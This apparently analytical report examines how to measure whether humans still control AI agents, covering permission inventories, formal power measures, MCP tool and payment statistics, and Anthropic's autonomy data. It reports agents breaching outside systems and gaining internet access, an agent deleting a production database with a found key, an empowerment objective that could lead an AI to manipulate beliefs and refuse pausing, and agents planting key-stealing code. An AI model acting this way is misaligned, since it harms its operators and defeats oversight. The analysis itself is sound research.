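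The Hugging Face case may also have a more ordinary explanation than a machine conspiracy. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, objects to calling the agents a civilisation because this distracts from OpenAI's human failures and inadequate safeguards. On this reading, OpenAI controlled its agents badly, and the incident is little evidence of whether a more careful company could have controlled them. That is a reasonable reply, but people have to operate the controls. If a leading AI company can overlook warning signs for weeks, control without alignment is harder in practice than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest.

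Containment is also weaker evidence than it seems. The Medicare agent was looking for health statistics, so its task may explain the limited damage as much as any barrier does. Much of the reassuring evidence comes from OpenAI's review of its own agents, and neither a company nor a government can count breaches that nobody has detected. Still, the claim is about lasting harm, and neither incident is known to have caused any.

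The idea that granted access sets a ceiling on what agents can do holds up less well. In the accidents that Stix and colleagues describe, agents misused powers that their users had left within reach. Here, agents got into systems belonging to other organisations, which had never granted them access. A list of every credential that OpenAI had given the Medicare agent would not have included the portal, because the agent needed no account there. Once an agent can use the internet, its effective authority depends partly on its skill and on security flaws in other people's systems.

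Both incidents also happened without widespread adoption. They involved internal models in research or evaluation, before any customer could have given them a credential. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide that risks materialise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed. They could reply that connecting an internal agent to live websites already counts as deployment. If so, surveys of how many firms use AI miss some of the deployment that matters most.

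Withholding permissions still reduces risk. Without internet access, the Medicare agent could not have reached the portal from its research task. During the Hugging Face incident, however, the agents obtained internet access, so a setting that denied it would have shown what OpenAI intended rather than what the agents could do. Permissions limit what an agent can do only while the controls enforcing them work against the particular model, so developers have to test those controls again whenever they give the agent a more capable model.

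## The case that access counts do not show who is in control

The online shop's developer could let her agent write all of the shop's code and gain more power over the shop, because she could then build features that were beyond her before. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the example of AI-written code to argue that many proposed measures fail to separate uses of AI that give people power from uses that take it away. Benjamin Boudreaux, who studies the erosion of human agency at the research organisation RAND, says in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that his own agency has in many ways grown with AI, since he can now code apps and build simulations.

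Helpful augmentation is hard to distinguish from harmful displacement. Kulveit and colleagues, who propose measuring AI's share of corporate decisions, list making this distinction as a research priority, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*.

Few writers define control, which is part of the difficulty. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people can lose control at one level and keep it at another. The developer may no longer know how each function works but still decide what the shop sells. People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it. If the agent's faulty update takes the shop offline for a week, the developer can't achieve her goals, but the agent isn't running the shop either. A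 count of the agent's permissions would be the same in all these cases.

### Testing whether people still have control

The post recommends supplementing adoption figures with evidence such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular way. It also proposes three signs of disempowerment: people become less able to predict important features of a system's behaviour, they report having lost power, or they approve the AI's decisions without properly reviewing them.

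To test prediction, an examiner could give the coding agent a task, ask the developer beforehand what the agent will change, and compare her answer with the result. The post gives the example of an artist, who has power if she can realise a particular vision. Prompting current AI systems for art is more like curation, because she chooses from whatever they produce. One commenter contrasts a piano with writing sound waves directly in code, which can produce any sound but is far less useful to most composers.

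However, being able to predict what will happen is not the same as controlling it. A prisoner knows exactly when the guards will lock the door but cannot stop them, while a manager may not know how a good engineer will fix a fault but still control whether the fix goes live. An examiner would therefore have to ask about the consequences that matter to the developer and keep up with the agent's output. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output, such as code.

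Self-reports are easier to collect, but people can be wrong about their own situation. Anthropic classified conversations that users of its Claude assistant had rated with a thumbs up or down by how likely each was to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more favourably than the baseline. Ratings fell below the baseline when users appeared to have acted on distorted values or sent messages that Claude had written for them. But users who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them still gave favourable ratings.

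This suggests that interviewers should ask people again after they have seen the consequences, and that some will not notice even then. The evidence doesn't transfer directly to coding agents, because Anthropic filtered out purely technical conversations. People who choose to leave a rating may also differ from those who don't.

Rubber-stamping is the easiest of the three to test. An examiner includes actions the overseer should flag and counts how many she approves. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) did this with actions that went beyond what the agent's task required. With a human in the loop, participants approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw in permission prompts, or 40%. Participants who had written their own permission policies approved 67%, but those policies determined which actions reached a prompt, so the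 comparison doesn't show that writing a policy made anyone less careful. Anthropic has also tested overseers in an internal study with 1,053 testers, according to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*.

The site's own evidence comes from a browser game in which players missed about a third of the threatening commands. Some of the game's examples were controversial. For example, a command that displays a certain settings file is harmless on most machines, but it discloses credentials if the user keeps them there. A planted action is a fair test only if the overseer has enough information to recognise it as wrong.

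The problem also arises outside software. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grading error when they believed that an AI system had made it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) cites older flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots failed to act on problems that an automated system had missed. These teachers and pilots had the expertise and the formal authority to object, and an access count would have shown them in charge.

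However, passing the test isn't enough to show that a reviewer is in control. Another commenter on the post points out that planted errors mostly catch failures the examiner expects, but miss institutional ones, such as a company that responds slowly to a correctly identified fault or ignores it for fear of liability. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a reviewer needs usable evidence, time, authority to intervene and a means of changing the outcome. The planted action mainly tests whether she uses the evidence and time she has, so she could pass by flagging every bad action even if her boss overrules her.

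### A formal measure of power

The post also suggests using formal definitions of power, and cites one by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They treat power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Suppose a decision-maker starts in a situation *s*, and a goal *R* assigns a reward to every situation. Let *V\*(s)* be the total reward from the best possible course of action, with a reward *t* steps away multiplied by *γ* to the power *t*, where *γ* is a number between 0 and 1. Then:

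POWER(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × the average, over possible goals, of [*V\*(s)* − *R(s)*]

Subtracting *R(s)* removes the reward for the starting situation, which the decision-maker can't influence. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1.

If the decision-maker can move straight to any of *n* outcomes and stay there, POWER is the average reward of the best outcome. When each reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, this average is *n* / (*n* + 1). One outcome gives 1/2 and two give 2/3, the values that Turner and colleagues report.

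Suppose the shop's developer has an afternoon to produce a new checkout page. She has time to write either of two versions by hand, while her agent could produce any of nine. In the last row of the table, the agent publishes a version without asking her, and its choice does not depend on what she wants.

| How the shop gets its page | Code written by AI | Outcomes she can choose from | Her POWER |
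|---|---|---|---|
| She writes it | None | 2 | 0.67 |
| The agent writes it and she chooses | All | 9 | 0.90 |
| The agent writes it and chooses | All | 1 | 0.50 |

The agent could have the same credentials in both of the last two rows. Letting it write the code increases her power in one row and reduces it in the other, and neither the agent's access nor the share of the code it writes shows which. The agent's autonomy does differ between the two rows, so the example is a stronger objection to measures of access and privileges than to measures of authority as a whole.

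POWER depends heavily on which goals go into the average. If the developer could only have wanted the page that the agent published, she would have the maximum POWER in the last row. The formula also assumes that she takes the best available course of action, so it overrates options that she doesn't understand. The post gives the example of an AI that hands someone a remote control to the universe without explaining the buttons. The person isn't particularly empowered, although a perfect player with the same remote would be.

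The post uses this example to warn that such measures may be bad targets for an AI system to maximise. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) studies an AI system that pursues a related measure of human power. The paper finds many desirable incentives, but also lists possible side effects, including strategically manipulating people's beliefs and sometimes refusing to be paused.

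*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) uses a different index, which does not assume that people choose perfectly once AI is involved. The index is what a person could attain alone minus what they can expect to attain with an AI adviser, given how they actually behave. Both are judged by the goals the person started with. Applied loosely to the table, the index is 0.67 − 0.50 = 0.17, a loss, when the agent chooses, and 0.67 − 0.90 = −0.23, a gain, when the developer chooses well. The paper does not address the case in which the adviser changes what the person wants.

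Both formulas make the idea of disempowerment more precise, but neither is close to being a usable statistic, because nobody can list every outcome open to a real company, let alone agree on which goals to average over.

### RAND's model of collective agency

Companies and governments usually make decisions as groups, so an individual's power only partly shows who is in control. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) models group decisions with social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach a joint choice. Its central idea is the decisive coalition, which the economist Kenneth Arrow introduced (*Arrow's Decisive Coalitions*, 2020). In its simplest form, a coalition is decisive if the group must prefer one option to another whenever all the coalition's members do. A decisive coalition is minimal if the loss of any member would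 stop it from being decisive.

Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. Take a committee of five employees who choose a company's suppliers by majority vote. Any three of them can settle the matter, so there are ten minimal decisive coalitions, all made up of people. The three pathways in the RAND model would change the committee in different ways:

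- Human disenfranchisement removes people from decisions. If automation costs two employees their seats, any two of the remaining three can decide, and the minimal coalition shrinks from three members to two.
- AI enfranchisement gives AI systems decision-making power. If two AI systems take the empty seats, there are again ten minimal coalitions of three, but only one consists entirely of people. When the two systems vote together, they need just one person on their side.
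- AI agenda control changes which options people see. Suppose the original five employees keep their votes, but an AI system picks three suppliers out of fifty for them to consider. All ten coalitions are still human, yet none of them can choose a supplier that the system left out.

Boudreaux calls agenda control practically invisible, because people wouldn't know about the excluded options. Counting coalitions could detect it only if investigators also asked who can keep a supplier off the list. Counting action tools would also miss it, because an agent needs only permission to read about suppliers to rank them.

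The model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The danger depends on who belongs to that coalition, because the same structure can exist without AI control. A committee that requires unanimity, for example, has only one minimal decisive coalition, its entire membership. In the end state that Boudreaux describes, AI systems are in control and would have to decide to give power back. People might also have lost the skills to take over, and removing the systems could be very costly. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, and that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes decisions.

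In the interview, Boudreaux suggests watching some simpler trends: how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how broad the AI's decision-making authority is. A falling override rate could mean that the recommendations have improved or that people have stopped checking them. Planting errors in the recommendations would help to distinguish the two. An inventory of permissions can partly show how broad an AI system's authority is, so the RAND approach doesn't make such inventories redundant.

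### Why access is still worth counting

The best reply to the post is that people can already observe access, while measures of control are at an early stage. Moon and Boudreaux write that there are no widely accepted metrics for tracking the erosion of human decision-making, and RAND is still developing its "agency audits". By contrast, a company can list its agents' credentials this week and then reassess their permissions at set intervals, as *The Loss of Control Playbook* advises.

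An agent's access also limits how much direct damage a failure can do, whoever was supposed to be in control. *When the Machine Decides* (2026), an opinion piece in The Washington Stand, an outlet of the advocacy group Family Research Council, describes an accident at the company PocketOS in April 2026. An AI agent ran into a login error, found an access key in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the company's production database and every backup in nine seconds, without asking anyone for approval. PocketOS eventually recovered the database. Interviewing the founder about whether he felt in control would not have shown how much the key could delete. A key without permission to delete backups would have reduced the damage no matter how attentive he was.

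The limit here is the agent's effective authority, because PocketOS may never have meant to give the agent that key. This limit doesn't cover harm done through people who follow an agent's advice.

Limiting an agent's access can also give people more real control over it. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that bounded permissions help keep consequential activity within limits that people can assess. Data & Society (2026), drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, treats setting an agent's task, constraints and permissions in advance as a form of oversight, which it calls steering. If the shop's developer blocks every command that could touch customer data or the live site, she can approve the remaining four hundred a week without much thought and at little risk. Her approval rate would look like rubber-stamping to anyone who didn't know what she had blocked. An examiner who started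 with a list of what the agent can reach would know to plant the test errors among the few actions that could do serious harm.

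## Tools and payment credentials given to agents

An inventory of agents' access is much more useful if it separates reading from acting. An online shop's agent can cause trouble by reading a customer file, but it needs an action tool to delete the file or refund all the file's orders. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, measured the two separately for 177,436 tools that developers published for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) between November 2024 and February 2026. Most of the published tools only read or analyse, but tools that can act account for most of the developers' downloads.

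### How Stein counted the tools

Merlin Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected MCP servers from GitHub and from Smithery, a registry of such servers. The GitHub search included projects that had at least one star and contained the words "mcp server" in their name, description, tags or documentation. The two sources produced 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to discard anything that wasn't an MCP server, and kept only servers that described their tools clearly. This left 19,388 servers with about nine tools each.

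The same model then labelled each tool by its direct effect. Perception tools, such as a search for concert tickets, read data. Reasoning tools analyse or plan. The rest are action tools, such as one that edits a file or adds a calendar entry. When human experts labelled samples of the tools, they agreed with the model 81% of the time.

To find out what work the tools support, Stein used O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, which lists 18,796 tasks. The list is too long for a model to process at once, so the model chose one of 12 broad areas, then a cluster within that area, and finally a single task. Experts agreed with its choice of broad area 78% of the time. The finer choices were less reliable, so Stein relies mainly on the broad areas.

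O\*NET also asks workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's money and reputation. Stein used the answers to rate the stakes of each tool. The rating therefore reflects the stakes of an occupation rather than of a particular action, so a tool that renames a database and one that deletes it would get the same rating if the model assigned both to database administrators.

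Stein weighted the tools by downloads, because a published tool may have no users. npm and PyPI, the standard libraries for JavaScript and Python software, had download records for 3,854 of the servers, or one in five. These records count downloads of whole servers, so Stein credited each download to every tool on the server. If a calendar server has one tool that lists appointments and another that cancels them, each download adds one to perception and one to action. If it had separate tools for cancelling, moving and renaming appointments, the same download would add three to action. The action share therefore depends partly on how finely programmers divide their software into tools.

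### From reading to acting

By this measure, action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Over the whole period, they made up 65% of downloads but only 36% of published tools, while perception tools made up 32% of downloads and 51% of published tools. Stein found a larger rise in the action share, from 21% to 71%, among servers from registered companies such as PayPal and Google, which account for more than half of all downloads.

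Stein attributes the rise mainly to general-purpose tools that control a web browser or a whole computer. These tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of those downloads were of tools that can act. A ticket-search tool can only search for tickets, but a browser tool lets the shop's agent test the checkout page and do almost anything else the developer could do in that browser, including buying things from any site where she is logged in.

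The trend depends on a few popular servers. Thirteen account for 79% of npm downloads, so a few wrong labels could noticeably change the percentages. Stein also recorded each server's tools only once, in October 2025 for any server that existed by then. A read-only server that gained editing tools before that date is therefore counted as able to act from its first month, which would make the measured rise smaller than the real one. The direction of the trend is probably right, but the exact percentages are less certain.

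Most of these tools are for software development and other IT work, which made up 67% of published tools and 90% of server downloads. Business management and finance came next, with 18% of tools but only 5% of server downloads. In Smithery's own usage records from January to August 2025, the IT share was about 80%, so downloads seem to overstate it somewhat.

Coding agents also help build the tools that other agents use. Stein searched the first 30 days of each project's history for traces of coding agents, such as a change credited to Claude Code. The share of new servers with such traces rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. The method misses many projects that used coding agents. In a sample of 197 projects, it flagged only 28% of those whose documentation a commercial detector judged AI-written, although AI-written documentation doesn't prove that an agent wrote the code.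 Some of the increase may also come from agents labelling their work more often. Even so, human programming effort probably limits the supply of tools much less than in early 2025.

### Why a download is not a call

A download means that a person or program installed a server. The agent may then call the server's tools ten thousand times or never. If the shop's developer starts her agent on a fresh virtual machine every morning, she may add a download a day without giving the agent any new authority, while a single copy kept on her laptop counts as one download however much the agent uses it. Monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, and nobody knows how much of the increase came from the same people installing servers more often.

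Download counts also leave out tools that need no installation, such as the many servers that agents connect to over the internet and the ready-made connectors in chat products like Claude. Stein warns that the counts may mostly show which tools developers are trying out, not which ones companies depend on every day.

Private tools are missing too, since a bank, for example, has no reason to publish the tool that releases its customers' transfers. Stein therefore treats the results as a lower bound on the actions available to agents. This applies especially to high-stakes work. The public medical tools process images but don't authorise prescriptions, and a hospital could have a private tool that does. But counting the private tools could raise or lower the action *share*, because companies also build many of them just for searching their own documents.

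The method may not last, since agents that write their own tools as they need them will leave nothing in a registry.

### Watching for payment tools

Most public action tools support medium-stakes occupations such as systems administration. Finance is the main exception, where far more action tools support high-stakes occupations than the overall pattern predicts. Stein's project was part of a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute and the Bank of England, and included a trial of monitoring payment tools for UK financial authorities.

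For the trial, the model graded each server's payment autonomy from 0 to 4. A server at level 1 can only show payment information, such as an invoice. At level 2 it can create a payment request or link, at level 3 it can pay through a company such as PayPal, and at level 4 it can pay directly, for instance from a cryptocurrency wallet. Human experts agreed with the model's grades 83% of the time. Stein's count of servers that could carry out payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

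That is a 34-fold increase, but the total number of published tools rose 36-fold over the same period. Payment servers therefore seem to have multiplied as part of the general growth in MCP servers rather than because of a particular interest in payments among developers. The trial is better evidence that registries can give early notice. A server for Coinbase wallets appeared on GitHub in January 2025 and an official one in April, before Coinbase's website announced a wallet for agents in mid-2025.

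### How people give agents the power to spend

A payment tool needs a credential to pay with. Suppose the shop's developer wants her agent to buy photographs for the website. She could let it use a browser in which she has saved the company's card. The seller would see an ordinary card purchase, and the agent could spend up to the card's limit on anything. An agent given a $50 task might therefore be able to spend $10,000. A single-use card number with a low limit would reduce the amount at risk, but The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* reports that Mastercard regards such numbers as a stopgap and doesn't support them as a solution.

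The card networks prefer tokenised cards, which replace the real card number with a substitute, or token. PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Put Tokens in Charge of AI Commerce* says both companies combine tokens with checks on the agent's identity and permissions. With Mastercard's Agent Pay, the merchant and the bank that issued the card both know that an agent is buying. A related product, Verifiable Intent, records what the buyer wanted, which would help in a dispute. In Business Standard's *In an AI world, compromised security will lead to fraud*, Mastercard's Matthew Driver says the network also needs a registry of agents and has to monitor whether a particular agent causes more disputes.

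*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) as a framework for verifying that a user authorised an agent's purchases. One form of proof is a mandate, an instruction the user signs digitally. The developer's mandate might allow "up to five photographs, $50 in total, before Friday", and a seller could refuse anything outside those terms. ACP, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, connects AI assistants to merchants so that users can complete a purchase within a conversation. ACP seems to leave the user as an approver on Feng's scale of autonomy, as long as she checks what she is buying.

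Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, took a different approach with x402, which lets software pay for things such as data or computing time while it requests them:

1. The agent asks a server for something, such as a weather forecast.
2. The server replies with a price and the web's long-unused code 402, "Payment Required".
3. The agent signs a payment authorisation with the key to its wallet and sends the request again.
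4. A company called a facilitator checks the authorisation, records the payment on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) and pays the network's fee.

Nobody has to approve the payment between the third and fourth steps. The money is nearly always USDC, a stablecoin (a digital token designed to stay worth one dollar). Cards are a poor fit for such small purchases. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that Stripe's standard US charge for an online card payment is 2.9% plus 30 cents, about 300 times the price of a request that costs a tenth of a cent.

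Stripe also developed MPP, a scheme for payments between machines, with the payments blockchain Tempo. As Dune explains, an agent using MPP can open a session with a preset spending limit and then make many tiny payments within it.

| What the agent uses | Scheme | What limits its spending | Who can tell that an agent paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored card | None needed | The card's limit and the bank's fraud checks | Often nobody |
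| Tokenised card | Visa Intelligent Commerce, Mastercard Agent Pay | Permissions tied to the token | The merchant and the card's issuer |
| Signed mandate | Google's AP2 | The terms the user signed | Anyone who checks the mandate |
| Checkout inside a chat | OpenAI and Stripe's ACP | The user, who completes the purchase | The assistant's provider and the merchant |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | Coinbase's x402 | The wallet's balance | Nobody, from the public ledger alone |

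A developer who gives an agent a plain wallet decides how much it can spend each time she tops it up. If she puts in $20, a faulty or hijacked agent can lose $20. A signed mandate could set an equally strict limit, but that limit holds only if the seller or the payment company enforces it.

### Announcements from the card networks

Visa and Mastercard have published much more about their plans than about their agents' spending. In December 2025 Visa reported "hundreds" of real purchases by agents in controlled trials with partners, and predicted that "millions" of people would use agents to complete purchases by the 2026 holiday season, according to Small Business Trends' *Visa Leads Push for AI-Powered Shopping as Secure Transactions Take Off*. On 18 November 2026 Visa extended a testing programme to merchants and their payment providers. The programme has more than 140 participants, but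 this figure doesn't measure how many payments agents make.

The Paypers reports that in Mastercard's earnings call for the third quarter of 2026, chief executive Michael Miebach said agentic commerce was in its "early days" and that the numbers were growing every week but were not yet significant overall. A growth rate is hard to use without the starting volume, because a network's purchases can double by rising from only 100 a week to 200.

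### Settled payments through x402

Blockchain payments are public, so researchers can count them without a company's permission. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the analysis company Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, Coinbase's blockchain. According to BTC-ECHO's *USDC im Aufwind?*, over 87% of these payments were for ten cents or less.

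Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted 136.7 million x402 payments on Base between September 2025 and June 2026, worth $44.1 million, or an average of about 32 cents each. They argue that the number of payments doesn't measure adoption because it is cheap to inflate. An operator could put $10 in a wallet, have it make ten thousand payments of a tenth of a cent to another wallet she owns, and then move the $10 back. The ledger would show ten thousand payments, though no one else had received any money. This would cost her almost nothing because the facilitator pays the network fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that the fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $356,000.

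Automatic timing, identical amounts and a shared source of funds usually help investigators to spot fake trading. They don't work well here, because a genuine agent may also pay a fixed price thousands of times from a wallet that its platform tops up. Ling and colleagues therefore traced whether the money ever reached someone outside the group of linked wallets it came from:

- 21% of payments were fictitious, because a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop.
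- 64% stayed within a group of linked wallets, though some of these groups may be legitimate platforms that hold money for many customers.
- 15% went to someone outside any group they could identify.

The fictitious payments made up 54% of the value, so at most $20.3 million could be genuine demand. Only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service listed in the main x402 catalogue. The range is wide because most recipients are anonymous, and it would be wrong to treat the lower figure as the best estimate. But the headline count of 138 million payments is a poor measure of how many purchases agents made.

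Chainalysis offers some evidence that use is becoming more purposeful. Nearly 90% of active wallets now get new funds within 30 days, up from 70% in the third quarter of 2025, and the median time from funding to first payment has fallen from 73 days to 18 minutes. But an operator who repeatedly moves the same money between her own wallets would also refill them and spend from them quickly, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the activity comes from real customers.

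Genuine demand can also come from ordinary software. Hodge, of the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, took $52.7 million of x402 payments made on three blockchains since May 2025 and removed self-payments, bulk transfers from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. He then applied two tests for agents. Under the loose test, a payer counts as an agent if its payments vary in size and average less than a dollar. The strict test also requires that this pattern last for months and that the payer either appear in a public registry of agents or pay more than one seller.

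Between 0.6% and 7.5% of the screened value passed, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million over about sixteen months. Hodge acknowledges that an agent always buying the same service at the same price would fail both tests. A script that varies its purchases could presumably pass the loose one. The tests are guesses about how agents behave, and nobody has checked them against wallets whose owners are known.

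The counting rule can matter even more than the tests. Ling and colleagues included only payments that a known x402 facilitator had submitted. Counting every payment on Base that used the same kind of signed authorisation would have raised the number of payments by less than 3%, but their value from $44 million to $772 million. Bitquery counted such authorisations on five blockchains and got a total of $2.59 billion for August 2026 alone. About 90% of that money moved on Arbitrum, which had only 2% of the payments. A few large transfers that probably have nothing to do with agents can therefore exceed the combined value of millions of tiny purchases.

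| Count | Period | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues: x402 on Base | 280 days to 23 June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Hodge: x402 on Base, Solana and Polygon | May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Jin and colleagues: x402 on Base | 30 days, collected 3 August 2026 | 11.6 million | $0.64 million |
| Bitquery: all signed USDC authorisations, five blockchains | August 2026 | 18.3 million | $2,590 million |

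Jin and colleagues found 16,892 buyers in the 30 days they studied, who spent an average of about $38 each, and 84,314 sellers, or five for every buyer. OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain security company, reported a much larger total in its July newsletter, with 75 million transactions worth $24 million in a recent 30-day period. That would be nearly half the total Hodge found over sixteen months. OpenZeppelin's figure may cover more blockchains or use a looser rule for counting transactions, but the newsletter doesn't give the rule, so nobody can compare the figure with the others.

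### Cars that agents bought

Blockchain counts also miss everything that agents buy through ordinary bank accounts. WeBuyCars, a South African vehicle dealer, says its AI agents have bought more than 2,800 vehicles (Moyo, 2026, *AI agents moving faster than security can handle*). The agents use machine-learning and language models to set prices and decide what to buy, with "minimal human intervention". Even at an average of $1,000 per car, which is surely too low, they would have committed $2.8 million, more than Hodge's upper estimate for all agents on x402.

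This is the company's own claim, and it leaves out most of what a measurement needs, including how many vehicles WeBuyCars bought in total over the same period, how often employees overruled the agents, and what "minimal" means. An employee might glance at every purchase or see only the unusual ones. The agents may not hold payment credentials, since a clerk could transfer the money after an agent has agreed the price. They would still have authority to commit the company's money, but a count of payment tools or wallets would not show this.

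### A common measure of agents' spending

Stein suggests that regulators track agents' actions as a share of all transactions, how concentrated those actions are, and whether agents tend to act at the same time. For payments, the most useful single figure would be the share of total payment value that agents initiate, using a definition shared by card networks, banks and blockchain analysts.

The definition would have to settle several points on which current counts differ. It could count a payment as agent-initiated if an AI agent chose the seller, the amount or the time of purchase. It should exclude money that returns to the payer, and specify whether it covers automated trading, in which programs have long placed orders by themselves. Most importantly, it should separate payments that a person confirmed from those that nobody confirmed, because the latter are closer to the unsupervised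 spending that Kulveit and colleagues want to measure. Suppose agents initiate $2 million of the $1 billion that a network settles in a month, and people confirm three-quarters of the $2 million. Agent-initiated payments would then be 0.2% of the total, but unconfirmed ones would be only 0.05%.

Card networks are in the best position to start measuring agents' purchases, because their tokens can identify those purchases at the time of payment. They would miss agents that use saved cards in a browser, so surveys of companies would have to cover those. Card networks could also publish the total spending limit on agents' active credentials, since an agent that spends $50 a month may have permission to spend $5,000. If that total rose quickly while spending without human confirmation stayed flat, companies would be giving agents financial authority well before the agents used it.

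## How often agents act without human approval

Payment records rarely show whether a person confirmed a purchase. Companies that make coding agents can measure approval more directly, because they build the approval prompt and can log the answers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses data from two sources. One is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the company can follow whole sessions. The other is its public API, which other companies use to build agents on Claude. Anthropic can't reliably link API requests into sessions, so it sampled 998,481 tool calls and examined each one separately.

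### How long Claude Code works before it stops

Anthropic timed each turn, from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

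It then fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users doubled. Anthropic suspects that the new users used the product differently, and that people returning from the holidays moved from hobby projects to more tightly defined work. Such an extreme percentile depends heavily on who is using the product, so it is weak evidence of whether a typical user became more trusting.

Turn lengths rose smoothly, however, even though Anthropic released new models during the period. If better models were the only cause, turn lengths should have jumped with each release. Anthropic concludes that there is a significant deployment overhang, meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise. When Anthropic's own employees used Claude, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from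 5.4 to 3.3.

If the overhang is real, people could give agents more autonomy without waiting for a better model. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that capability isn't holding adoption back. But it also means autonomy could rise as quickly as people change their settings.

Comparing turn lengths with METR's time horizon is not a reliable way to measure the overhang, because METR counts the time a person would need for a task and Anthropic counts the time the agent takes. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR put it at nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, while the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. If the online shop's developer would need five hours for a repair and the agent finishes it in twenty minutes, the repair counts as five hours for METR and twenty minutes for Anthropic. A 42-minute turn could therefore contain more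 than five hours of human work, and a faster model would have shorter turns without being any less autonomous.

METR also tests models without human help on tasks with no real consequences, and few people would accept a 50% failure rate on a live shop. Anthropic acknowledges that the two measures aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's evidence that an overhang exists is stronger than its evidence for any estimate of the size. To measure it, researchers would have to give the same model the same tasks under progressively looser supervision and see when the results got worse.

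### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

During the study, Claude Code's default was to ask users to approve actions manually. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, which rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic attributes the increase to users gradually gaining trust, but it may be partly because people who stay for 750 sessions were more trusting from the beginning.

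Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic thinks experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent, intervening when something goes wrong. On Feng's scale, this would be a move from approver towards observer.

This is plausible, but people interrupt agents for many reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Claude classified 32% as supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17% as reactions to Claude being slow, stuck or excessive. Other users already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. None of the five most common reasons explicitly involves preventing damage, so the interruption rate is a better measure of how much people steer an agent than of how well they guard against accidents. Anthropic adds that experienced users may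 bring harder tasks, which need more human input.

Claude Code also stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest. In 35% of the stops that Anthropic classified, it offered the user a choice between approaches. In 12% it requested missing credentials or access, and in 11% it sought approval before an action. These questions are a useful check only when the agent recognises that it is unsure.

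### Risk and autonomy in individual tool calls

For the API sample, Anthropic asked Claude to score each tool call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. It then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores within each cluster. The clusters below are among those with the most extreme averages.

| What the agent was doing | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that computer systems were running properly | 1.1 | 8.0 |
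| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Deploying bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Planting disguised code that steals API keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |

Anthropic believes many of the riskiest calls, including apparent thefts of data, were security evaluations. It also can't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades went through. A risk score of 2.2 for unsupervised trading seems low, which is a good reason to follow Anthropic's advice to use the scores only to compare actions with one another.

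About 73% of calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, which is a much weaker condition than a person approving the action. Agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement, made 80% of calls. When Anthropic checked the classifications, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. For example, a conversation can contain a user's message because the agent is moderating it. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. The estimates could also miss some involvement, because a customer's employees may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see them.

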